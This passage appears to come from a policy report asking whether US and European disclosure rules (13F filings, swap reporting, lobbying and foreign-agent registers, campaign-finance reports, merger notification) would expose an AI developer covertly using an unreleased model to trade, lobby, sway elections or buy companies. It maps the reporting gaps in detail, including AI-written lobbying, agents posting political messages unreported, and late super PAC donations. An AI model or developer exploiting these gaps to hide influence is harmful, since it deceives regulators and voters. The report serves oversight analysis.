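The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known AI investor of 2026, shows how much a reader can learn from a 13F. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024 to bet on rapid progress in AI and on the companies that supply it. In July 2026 AI shares fell, the fund's lenders demanded cash, and it sold much of its share portfolio to Citadel, a larger investment firm.

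Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* describes the fund's filing for September 30. The fund held more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing for AI, and smaller stakes, together worth about $91 million, in Cleanspark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi. It also held call options, which gain value when the share price rises, on companies including the memory maker Sandisk and the data-centre power supplier Bloom Energy. A reader could see from the filing that Aschenbrenner was betting on demand for computing and electricity.

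But the filing came out in mid-November, and SharonAI's shares had already fallen by 58% in October. If the fund had kept its whole stake, it would have lost about $255 million that month. Hedgeweek points out that the filing didn't show whether it had. The report of the fund's June 30 holdings also wasn't due until mid-August, after the sale to Citadel.

Form 13F also leaves out much of the fund's business. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, report that the fund had invested in SK Hynix, a chipmaker listed in South Korea, and had borrowed from banks to enlarge its bets. The form includes neither Korean shares nor loans. It omits private companies too, which made up about 30% of the portfolio, according to BigGo Finance's description of a letter to the fund's investors in *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness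 Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026).

Even basic facts remained uncertain. Hedgeweek reports that the fund sold its entire public portfolio in July, while Zuckerman and colleagues say Citadel bought only the part financed with borrowed money. Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, wrote that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026 and had nine positions left. According to the investor letter, it was up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, despite losing 65% in the third quarter. The 92% may be the fall in the value of the holdings on the form, which would mostly reflect the sale to Citadel rather than investment losses.

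The letter's figures also suggest that success with AI shares is weak evidence of a secret model. The fund was up 88.5% after a 65% loss, so it must have been up almost 440% at the end of June (1.885 ÷ 0.35 is about 5.4). That gain can be explained without a hidden AI system, because Aschenbrenner had published his views on AI, made concentrated bets on them and borrowed heavily, and for a while the market moved his way. A developer that earned the same returns using an unreleased model might file a very similar 13F.

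Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) reports that Citadel made a profit unwinding the positions it bought. Citadel had to know exactly what it was buying, and the banks had to know what they were lending against. These firms understood the portfolio far better than the public did, but they had commercial reasons to keep the details private.

### How Archegos hid its holdings

Bill Hwang's Archegos Capital Management is the best-documented case of an investor hiding very large holdings with swaps. Archegos managed Hwang's own fortune, so it had no outside investors to inform. In March 2020 it had about $1.5 billion of capital and $10 billion of exposure to shares. A year later, according to the SEC, it had more than $36 billion of capital and about $160 billion of exposure, concentrated in a few companies such as the broadcaster ViacomCBS.

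Archegos held most of these positions through total return swaps with several of the world's largest banks. The banks bought shares to hedge the swaps, so the public record showed them as large holders. Each bank could see only its own contracts with Archegos, and when banks asked about its positions elsewhere, Archegos staff lied about how large and concentrated they were. Hwang had become the most important investor in some of these companies without filing a public report on those positions.

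Archegos's position came to light only because it failed. ViacomCBS announced a sale of new shares on March 22, 2021, its share price fell, and within days Archegos couldn't pay what it owed its banks. The banks seized and sold the shares, and together lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. A jury convicted Archegos's founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud and market manipulation in July 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

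Regulators can see more now because, since November 2021, dealers have had to report share-based swaps to central databases, including who is on each side. The largest dealers have also had to register with the SEC and meet its rules on capital and collateral. If a developer built a similar position today, SEC staff could in principle add up its contracts across all the banks. But they would have to decide to do so, and then combine the total with share orders from the audit trail, which doesn't cover swaps.

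The public can see hardly any more than it could in 2021. That December the SEC proposed that anyone with a very large swap position should report it promptly. According to AIMA, a hedge-fund industry body, the reports would have been public and would have covered related holdings as well as the swaps. For swaps on shares, the proposed threshold was as low as $300 million, far below the invented developer's $5 billion position. The SEC (2023) reopened the proposal for comment but never adopted it, and Proskauer lists it among fourteen proposals the agency has since withdrawn.

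A developer would also be less likely than Archegos to expose itself by accident. Archegos had borrowed so much that a few days of falling share prices ruined it, and the forced sales alerted the market. A developer with as much cash as Anthropic raised in its listing could fund most of a $5 billion position itself, so it could absorb a month of losses and keep its swaps.

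## Whether lobbying and foreign-agent registers would show the influence

Lobbying is easier to trace than a run of clever trades, because a company with registered lobbyists in Washington must file a public report under its own name every quarter. The report shows which subjects the company lobbied on and roughly what it spent, but not which officials it talked to or what it offered them. A developer could also influence the government in several ways that do not appear in the report. The United States keeps a second, much more detailed register for agents of foreign interests, but an AI developer would rarely have to join it.

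### Who counts as a lobbyist

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is a paid employee or contractor who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. An in-house lobbyist's client is the employer. A lobbying contact is a communication with a covered official about matters such as legislation, policy, a federal contract or a nomination. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), research and planning count towards the 20% if they are meant for use in such contacts.

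Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff, the top political appointees in each department, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants aren't covered, even senior ones. A developer's staff could therefore talk every week to the government scientists who test AI models without making a lobbying contact.

The same person has to meet both tests. The guidance gives the example of two lawyers working for one client. One contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for that client on lobbying. The other spends 25% but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

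Once a company has a lobbyist, it must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 of income from the client. Registration is due within 45 days of the second lobbying contact, or of hiring someone to make such contacts if that comes first. The company then reports its lobbying within 20 days of the end of each quarter. By July 30 and January 30 each year, the company and each of its listed lobbyists also report certain political contributions. A chief executive who isn't a listed lobbyist doesn't file a contribution report.

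The large AI developers have already registered, so the quarterly reporting deadline matters most for them. If a developer's lobbyist called a senator on October 1, 2026, the company wouldn't have to report any lobbying of the Senate until January 20, 2027, 111 days later. If the rough estimate of a two-to-three-month lead is right, a model that was secret at the time of the call might be on sale by then.

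### Reading a developer's report

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, signed on July 20, is a good example of what the public learns from these filings. It names seven in-house lobbyists and sorts their work into seven subject areas, including defence, energy and labour. Under each it lists bills and topics, such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Energy Infrastructure". The lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

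No official's name appears, because the law doesn't require one. A company also doesn't have to reveal whether it supported or opposed a bill. The House guidance tells companies to describe each issue well enough for the public to understand it from the report alone. The description "Provisions related to Artificial Intelligence" hardly meets that standard for a defence bill hundreds of pages long.

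Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and that the company's models then went offline while it scrambled to negotiate. Anthropic's lobbying report lists both the department and export controls, but the same entries would fit routine lobbying about chip sales to China. A reader who hadn't followed the news could not tell from them that the company had just been through an emergency.

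The report also lists military procurement and "Supply Chain Risk" among its topics, but doesn't list the Defense Department among the agencies. The omission may well be correct, despite Anthropic's long dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use Claude, because a company lists only the agencies that its lobbyists contacted. A chief executive who spends less than 20% of their time on lobbying doesn't count as a lobbyist, so their conversations with the defence secretary needn't be listed. Exemptions also cover much of what lawyers tell an agency during a lawsuit.

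Leaving out senior executives is probably the most serious gap for a developer with a secret lead, since so few people would know about the model. In one example in the guidance, a defence contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to discuss renewing a contract. The contractor must include the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary in its lobbying expenses, but it doesn't name the executive. If an AI developer's chief executive privately offered a cabinet secretary early access to an unreleased model, the company's quarterly total might rise by a few thousand dollars, and rounding to the nearest $10,000 could hide the increase.

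A developer can also lobby through a trade association. The developer must include the lobbying part of its dues in its own lobbying total. But the association names a member as an affiliate only if that member pays more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and helps to plan or direct it, so a member that pays a lot but leaves the planning and direction to others can stay off the association's registration.

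### Influence that stays off the form

| Way of influencing the government | Why it can stay out of the lobbying report | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising that urges voters to contact Congress | The usual definition covers direct contacts with officials | The advertisements |
| Strategy advice from a former official | An adviser who contacts nobody isn't a lobbyist | The fee, as an unlabelled part of a registered client's total |
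| Research that the developer funds | It counts only if people prepare it for use in lobbying contacts | The researchers' own disclosures |
| Work under an existing government contract | Communications that the contract requires are exempt | Public records of federal contracts |
| A seat on a federal advisory committee | The committee's work is exempt | Membership lists and minutes |
| Written answers to an official's specific questions | Exempt | A freedom-of-information request |
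| Classified discussions | Exempt if reporting them would reveal legally protected information | Usually nothing |

Some companies calculate their lobbying expenses under tax rules instead, and those totals include public campaigns and state lobbying. The totals don't separate out federal lobbying, so companies' figures aren't always comparable.

The best-known strategy adviser is Tom Daschle, a former leader of the Senate Democrats. He left the Senate in 2005 and advised companies with business in Washington for about a decade before registering as a lobbyist.

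Funded research can be more persuasive than lobbying because it appears to come from someone neutral. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had helped pay for hundreds of academic papers that supported its position on regulation, paying $5,000 to $400,000, and that some authors hadn't disclosed the money. Google said the researchers were independent, and many of them may have held the same views anyway. An AI developer could do the same with cash or free computing. If its lobbyists commissioned a paper to hand to legislators, the cost should appear in its lobbying total, but the developer would have nothing to report if it funded a professor whose conclusions it could predict and a legislator later read the paper.

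Private briefings are harder to classify. Anthropic and OpenAI had obvious security reasons to warn the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public. A warning with no request attached may not be lobbying, but it can still earn a company goodwill.

The government has also made some early access to models routine. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government models to test for up to 30 days before release. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence, says OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House. Lobbying to shape such an order belongs in a quarterly lobbying report, but most contact after testing starts probably doesn't, because much of it is technical and involves career staff.

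### Lobbying that an AI model does

Because the legal tests measure people's time and contacts, a developer could change the result by giving lobbying work to a model. Suppose an employee works 500 hours in a quarter and spends 120 of them on lobbying, mostly research and drafting. That is 24%, so she is a lobbyist if she also contacts officials more than once. If a model did 80 hours of that work and she worked 80 fewer hours, she would spend 40 of her 420 hours on lobbying, or under 10%. If none of her colleagues met the test either, the company wouldn't have to register.

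Large developers would benefit from this only if they employed no lobbyists, which seems unlikely. For them, the bigger effect would be on the spending totals they report. As an invented example, suppose a developer wants 10,000 briefing notes, each tailored to a particular legislator, aide or committee. At two hours each and $100 an hour, staff would cost $2 million. If a model could write each note for 40 cents of computing, the cost would be $4,000. A developer could therefore lobby far more while reporting less spending. The recipients would still see the notes, though each might see only their own.

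If an AI agent emailed officials by itself, the emails would probably be lobbying contacts on the company's behalf. But the law defines a lobbyist as an individual, and it isn't clear which individual, if any, would count as having made those contacts.

### What developers spend, and what a jump would mean

Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and a record $1.97 million in the second. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, also a record, according to Quartz (2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk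 antitrust* (2026).

These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying cost about 0.01% of its revenue in the following quarter. AI companies, their leaders and their investors have put far more into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports a total of over $180 million for the 2026 midterms.

Lobbying spending is also a weak indicator of who has the best AI. Meta outspent every other large technology company in the third quarter, but the strongest models on sale came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Older companies have bigger Washington offices and more to protect. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the first quarter, including 88 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta.

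If a developer's lobbying total doubled, a reader could reasonably conclude that it wanted something from the government or feared something. Many explanations would be more plausible than an unreleased lead. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and Anthropic's increase came as it dealt with export controls and the Pentagon. Spending is also rising across the industry, so a jump at one developer would have to be very large to stand out. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, with the fourth quarter up 38% on a year earlier.

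A change in the subjects an AI developer lobbies on would probably be more informative than a change in its spending. If a developer that had always lobbied on export controls and safety began lobbying on bank charters or the rules for owning power stations, its next report should list the new subjects. They would suggest where the company planned to expand, though they wouldn't prove it had a better model. An unchanged list would be only weak evidence that nothing was happening, because so much can stay off the form.

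### Whether lobbyists comply

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) covers 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports filed for the year to June 2025. Lobbyists could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94% of reports, and the list of individual lobbyists for an estimated 80%. These estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The law doesn't require lobbyists to keep the documents, so a missing one doesn't prove that a report was wrong.

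The results were worse for previous government jobs, which lobbyists must disclose if they held them within the past 20 years. About 22% of reports may have omitted some of these jobs, which are among the few clues to which officials a lobbyist knows. GAO also compared 160 contribution reports with federal election records and found omissions in 14.

These findings suggest that registered lobbyists mostly report what the law requires. GAO doesn't look for people who should have registered and didn't, or check whether the reports cover all the lobbying. This audit would miss a developer that kept its most important contacts outside the disclosure system.

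Enforcement consists mainly of reminders. Over ten filing years, officials in Congress referred 12,391 missing reports to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, and lobbyists had filed about 46% of them by December 2025. The office reported no civil or criminal action against lobbyists under the act in 2025. For this work, it had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals, and its full-time investigator had retired.

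The maximum civil penalty is $200,000 per violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in under two minutes. Penalties have been rare and often smaller. In 2015 the Carmen Group, a lobbying firm, agreed to pay $125,000 over missing reports, at the time one of the largest settlements under the act. The prison term of up to five years might worry executives more, but prosecutors have to prove a knowing and corrupt violation. They seem to have first used this provision in 2020, against Jack Abramoff, the lobbyist whose earlier corruption scandal had led Congress to toughen the law.

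### When a developer would be a foreign agent

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. It applies to people and companies that do political, publicity or similar work in the United States at the request or under the direction or control of a foreign principal, which can be a government, political party, company or individual abroad. An agent must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to do the work and report every six months after that.

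These reports are much more useful than ordinary lobbying reports. Agents file their contracts, list their payments, and describe their political work, including whom they contacted, when and about what. If a developer had to register, the public might learn that its chief executive had discussed chip exports with a particular senator on a particular day.

But the law has broad exemptions for private, nonpolitical business and for activities that don't predominantly serve a foreign interest. Someone lobbying for a foreign company can usually file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary.

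Foreign states already own parts of the leading developers. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, invested in OpenAI in 2024. Taking a state's money doesn't by itself make a developer the state's agent. Lobbying registrations must name any foreign owner with at least 20% of the company, but at OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 20% stake would cost $250 billion. A state could invest $50 billion, own 4%, and not be named unless it helped to direct or pay for the lobbying.

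A foreign customer could make it harder to judge whether a developer should register as a foreign agent. Suppose a Gulf state agrees to buy $10 billion of AI services if the developer can get permission to export the chips. When the developer lobbies the Commerce Department for a licence, it can plausibly argue that it is pursuing its own sale. If the state also asks it to lobby for fighter jets, that argument fails for the jets, and the developer should probably register. Outsiders would have trouble telling these cases apart, since the request might be a single sentence in a private meeting.

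Two cases suggest how difficult enforcement would be. Tom Barrack, an investor and friend of Donald Trump, ran a firm that received hundreds of millions of dollars from Gulf state funds. Prosecutors charged him under a related law with secretly acting for the United Arab Emirates, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. That year the Justice Department sued Steve Wynn, who had owned casinos in Macau, to make him register as a foreign agent. It alleged that in 2017 he had passed on a Chinese official's request to President Trump partly to protect his business there, which he denied. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the case because the government couldn't force him to register after the alleged relationship had ended. The court didn't decide whether he had been an agent.

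Enforcement has since become narrower. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct similar to traditional espionage, and the department's foreign-agent unit to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. After the Wynn ruling, a civil suit might also pose little risk to a developer that did a foreign government a favour and then stopped acting for it. A month before Bondi's memo, the department proposed a rule that would have made the commercial exemption harder to use when a political activity served a foreign government's interests, but it doesn't appear to have adopted a final version.

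### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Transparency Register has no 20% time test, and it covers meetings, communication campaigns and commissioned research intended to influence EU policy. Registration is formally voluntary, but members of the European Commission won't meet lobbyists who haven't registered. Spending is harder to track than in Washington because organisations report it only once a year and in broad bands. Meetings are easier to track, since commissioners, their close advisers and senior managers publish whom they met and on what subject, normally within two weeks. If a developer discussed an unreleased model with a commissioner, the public would probably learn of the meeting, though the published subject might be only "AI policy" or something similar.

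Britain's lobbying register covers consultants but not a company's own staff, although ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations. Its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since July 2025, is closer to the American foreign-agent law. Anyone directed by a foreign power to influence UK politics must register within 28 days, and stricter rules apply to work for Russia and Iran. Funding alone doesn't count as direction, and regulations exempt some arrangements with state investment funds. A Gulf fund could therefore own part of a developer that was lobbying British ministers, and neither would have to register unless the fund's government had directed the lobbying.

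## Whether campaign-finance reports would show the spending

American campaign-finance reports are faster and more specific than lobbying reports. In the last weeks before an election, a group that campaigns for or against a candidate must report its spending within a day and name the candidate. The names of its donors can take much longer to appear, and some never do. The reports also measure influence in dollars, so they may miss much of it if AI makes talking to voters very cheap.

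### What a company can give

Congress banned corporate gifts to federal candidates in 1907, and the ban now covers parties too. A company can set up a political action committee (PAC) that gives to candidates, but the money must come from people such as its staff and shareholders. Anthropic formed one in April, and employees can each give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Such a PAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

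Much larger sums go through super PACs, which can raise unlimited amounts from people and companies because they make only independent expenditures. An independent expenditure openly supports or opposes a candidate without being coordinated with any candidate. A company can also make independent expenditures itself. A developer with a federal contract generally can't give to a super PAC, but its executives can still give their own money.

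The developer could also spend through a nonprofit. A "social welfare" group can campaign as long as politics isn't its main purpose, and it doesn't have to name donors who give for its general work. If it passes money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit as the donor.

In *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), the Supreme Court also lifted the limits on what parties can spend in coordination with their candidates. An executive's gift to a party can now help a particular candidate more, but the party must still name the executive.

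| Record | Reporting threshold | Reporting lag | Does it name the donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures up to the 20th day before an election | $10,000 | 48 hours | Not a super PAC's donors |
| Independent expenditures after that | $1,000 | 24 hours | Not a super PAC's donors |
| A super PAC's regular reports | Donors of more than $200 a year | Quarterly or monthly in an election year, with extra reports around the general election | Yes |
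| A nonprofit's annual tax return | Most larger groups | Four and a half to ten and a half months after the year ends | Not to the public |

A company that spends its own money faces the same 24-hour and 48-hour deadlines and has to file under its own name.

### A donation made on October 15

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects these reports, sets the cut-off for the pre-election report at 20 days before a general election. On the FEC calendar for the November 3, 2026 election, that report covered money received up to October 14 and was due on October 22. The next report covered the period up to November 23 and was due on December 3, a month after the vote.

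If an executive gave a super PAC $5 million on October 15, the super PAC could spend it all on advertising before the election. The public would learn about each large purchase within a day, but the super PAC wouldn't have to name the executive until December 3, a month after the election. The rule that candidates must report large late donations within 48 hours doesn't apply to super PACs.

Late money of this kind appeared in 2026. Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, began running advertisements in mid-October. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that it spent $2.51 million on one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina, but lists no money raised by September 30, when the tracker's fundraising data end. Journalists knew that it belonged to a larger industry network, so voters could guess roughly who was behind it. They would have had much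 less information about who was behind Lead Left PAC, which had no known connection to AI. It spent over $2.4 million on Democratic primaries before it was three weeks old, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026).

### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm that backs Republicans and another that backs Democrats.

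| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures | $37.3 million by late November | $26.4 million by December 1 |
| Money its super PACs reported raising | $80.8 million | About $29.7 million by September 30 |
| Main source of that money | Four named people | A nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors |
| Affiliated nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

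The figures for Public First combine its three super PACs and exclude transfers between them. They come from Transformer's tracker, including *Defending Our Values PAC*. The other column's figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

The donors to Leading the Future's super PACs were easy to trace. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. These gifts made up about 93% of the total. The last of them came in February 2026, and the report covering it was due in April, more than six months before the November election.

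About 82% of the money for Public First's super PACs came from its nonprofit, Public First Action. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the nonprofit's only disclosed donor in April. Anthropic (2026) has since raised its support to $40 million, on the condition that none of it goes towards electing or defeating candidates. So the election money must have come from other donors, unless the nonprofit broke that condition. Anthropic's gift may still have helped indirectly, by paying for the nonprofit's other work and leaving more of the other donations for elections. The super PACs also had named donors, including several Anthropic researchers and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

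The industry's side also has a lot of money from donors the public can't identify. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, far more than its super PACs have reported. Some of the rest probably went to Build American AI, which had about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Build American AI planned to spend on advertising and organising in favour of data centres. Groups often don't have to report issue advertising to the FEC if it doesn't urge a vote for anyone. Public First sent much more of its anonymous money to super PACs than the industry's side did.

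These reports are weak evidence of a secret lead. They show that people at two rival developers cared a great deal about AI policy, which both developers said openly. Brockman would have had much the same reason to donate whether OpenAI's best internal model was one month or one year ahead. The amounts are also unremarkable. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency industry's spending at $170 million, more than twice that of the AI super PACs.

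The two networks also gained little from their spending. More than a third of their independent expenditures concerned one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost his primary to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

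### Who did the work

Super PACs have to name the firms they pay, but those firms can pass the work to others. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that Leading the Future's two main spending arms had each sent more than 90% of their money to two Delaware companies, registered on the same day at mail-centre addresses (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, puts the total at more than $30 million by late October. If a developer had lent these companies an unreleased model to pick audiences and write advertisements, the super PAC's reports would not have shown it.

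The advertisements may tell viewers little about the sponsor's interests. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

State elections have separate rules. Meta has put $110 million into super PACs that largely back candidates in state races, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Someone who checked only the FEC's website could miss most of that.

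### Messages that an AI system writes and posts

Most of the cost of advertising is airtime. A developer could instead have its own AI agents write posts and talk to voters online, where distribution is often free. Federal rules handle this poorly because much depends on whether someone paid to place the message.

The FEC's definition of a "public communication" covers broadcasting, newspapers, mass mailings, telephone banks and other political advertising to the general public. The definition determines which messages need a label naming the sponsor and is also part of the test for coordination with a candidate. Online messages count only if someone pays to place them on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. The FEC wrote this internet exception in 2006, when it worried about burdening bloggers.

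The term "contribution" is broader and includes money or "anything of value" that someone gives to influence a federal election, but not the time of unpaid volunteers. A separate exemption covers individuals' unpaid political activity online, even if they use someone else's computers and software.

A developer probably couldn't treat its AI agents as campaign volunteers, because they aren't individuals and the company pays to run them. An engineer who used the model to help a campaign after work would have a stronger claim to be volunteering. But employees may use company facilities for volunteer work only if this doesn't increase the company's operating costs, so an engineer who ran thousands of agents on company servers would probably break the rules.

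| What the developer does | Public communication? | Likely treatment | Value to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a website to show AI-written advertisements urging votes for Smith | Yes | Independent expenditure | Placement and production costs |
| Has its agents post the same message free of charge | No | Probably an independent expenditure | Computing and staff time |
| Has its agents praise Smith's policies without urging a vote | No | Probably nothing to report | None |
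| Lets Smith's campaign use an unreleased model free of charge | Not a communication | Usually an illegal corporate contribution | The normal market price, if there is one |
| Has an AI system telephone 10,000 voters | Yes, if more than 500 calls in 30 days are substantially similar | Depends on what it tells them | Calls, computing and staff time |

The rules leave the biggest gap in the third case. Spending by anyone other than a political committee counts as an independent expenditure only if it expressly urges people to elect or defeat a candidate, which an AI agent can easily avoid doing. It could spend ten minutes explaining why a candidate is right about hospitals without mentioning voting. A second set of rules covers advertisements that merely name a candidate shortly before an election, but it applies only to broadcast, cable and satellite.

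Free use of an unreleased model would also be hard to price, because the FEC values free goods and services at the "usual and normal charge" and nobody sells such a model. If a campaign used one for work that consultants would do for $500,000, and the computing cost $2,000, the developer could argue for the lower figure. It might also argue that the service wasn't a contribution at all. In 2018 the FEC let Microsoft give political customers extra protection against hackers at no charge, because the company would offer it without regard to party and for business reasons. A developer could describe early access to a model in similar terms.

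The law on coordinating free posts with a candidate is also unsettled. In the 2016 election, a super PAC called Correct the Record worked openly with Hillary Clinton's campaign and relied on the internet exception. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the exception doesn't cover spending only loosely connected to an online post, so the cost of research or polling might not be exempt. The computing used to write a post is much more closely connected to it, so a developer could argue that this cost remains exempt.

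Bills such as the Disclose Act would make groups that spend on federal campaigns name their major donors, and the Honest Ads Act would extend more rules to online advertising, as the Brennan Center explains. These bills would do much more to expose anonymous money than free posts. The EU's political advertising law, which has mostly applied since October 2025, is broader because its definition includes messages an organisation produces in-house as well as those it pays others to carry.

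### How far AI conversations change political views

Free messages matter only if they persuade people. Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 suggest that conversations with AI can, at least among people who agree to take part.

In a *Science* study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was about 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. The setup that combined the most effective techniques moved people about 16 points, and 26 points if they had started out opposed. For the conversations that the researchers followed up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. The most persuasive setup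 also produced many more false claims.

In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with an AI model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of typical video advertisements in earlier elections. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland had larger effects than the American one, moving opposition voters by about 10 points.

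It is less clear that having a better unreleased model would help much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much training computing added only about 1.6 points of persuasion, while extra training aimed at persuasion made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A rival or a political consultant could do that extra training on a model anyone can download. The experiments used models that are now well behind the best on sale, so the relationship between computing and persuasion might not hold for much stronger ones.

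The main practical difficulty in using AI to persuade voters is getting them to talk to it. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter with AI would cost between $48 and $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. They also thought that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. On those numbers, AI persuasion would still cost enough to show up in the reports, because the developer would have to pay to find an audience.

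Suppose a developer used its popular chatbot to hold a million political conversations at five cents each, and 1% of those people changed their vote. The developer would have spent $50,000 to change 10,000 votes. An ordinary campaign that spent $100 for each vote it changed would need $1 million. The developer would probably have to report the $50,000 if the chatbot told people how to vote, but it might have nothing to report if the chatbot only argued about issues. The 1% is invented, and a real figure could be much lower, because participants in an experiment finish conversations that other people would abandon. Researchers could discover a slant in a public chatbot by asking it questions, but they would have more trouble detecting agents that posed as ordinary people. In an experiment that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum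 for about four months, and the moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them.

### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to make most decisions. In the weeks before the midterms it had two, according to CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). It has lacked a quorum for 19 months, its longest period without one in half a century, and Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that it will probably dismiss dozens of complaints. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that former Republican commissioners fear Democrats could block the president's nominees indefinitely.

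FEC staff still collect reports, publish them and write to committees about apparent mistakes, so the public record has mostly survived. But the commissioners can't open an investigation, agree on a fine or write new rules. The complaint about the Delaware companies therefore can't proceed for now unless Campaign Legal Center goes to court. The law lets a complainant sue the FEC if it hasn't acted within 120 days. If the FEC then ignores a court order, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. The Justice Department can also prosecute deliberate violations, such as giving in someone else's name, as FTX executives did before the 2022 midterms.

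The FEC also can't currently issue advisory opinions, which tell people in advance whether a plan is legal. A developer therefore couldn't get an official answer on whether its AI agents' posts count as expenditures or how to value them.

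## Whether merger notification would catch acquisitions

A developer that used its lead to buy big American companies would usually have to notify two antitrust agencies and wait before completing each deal. Lobbying and campaign-finance reports, by contrast, are filed after the event. But the public can't read the merger filings. The developer could also get much of what it wanted from another company without buying it, by licensing the company's technology and hiring its staff. Or it could use its AI to compete with the company, which requires no filing.

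### How notification works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires buyers and sellers to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of deals above a certain size. Before the act, the agencies often heard about a merger only after the companies had combined, when it was much harder to separate them.

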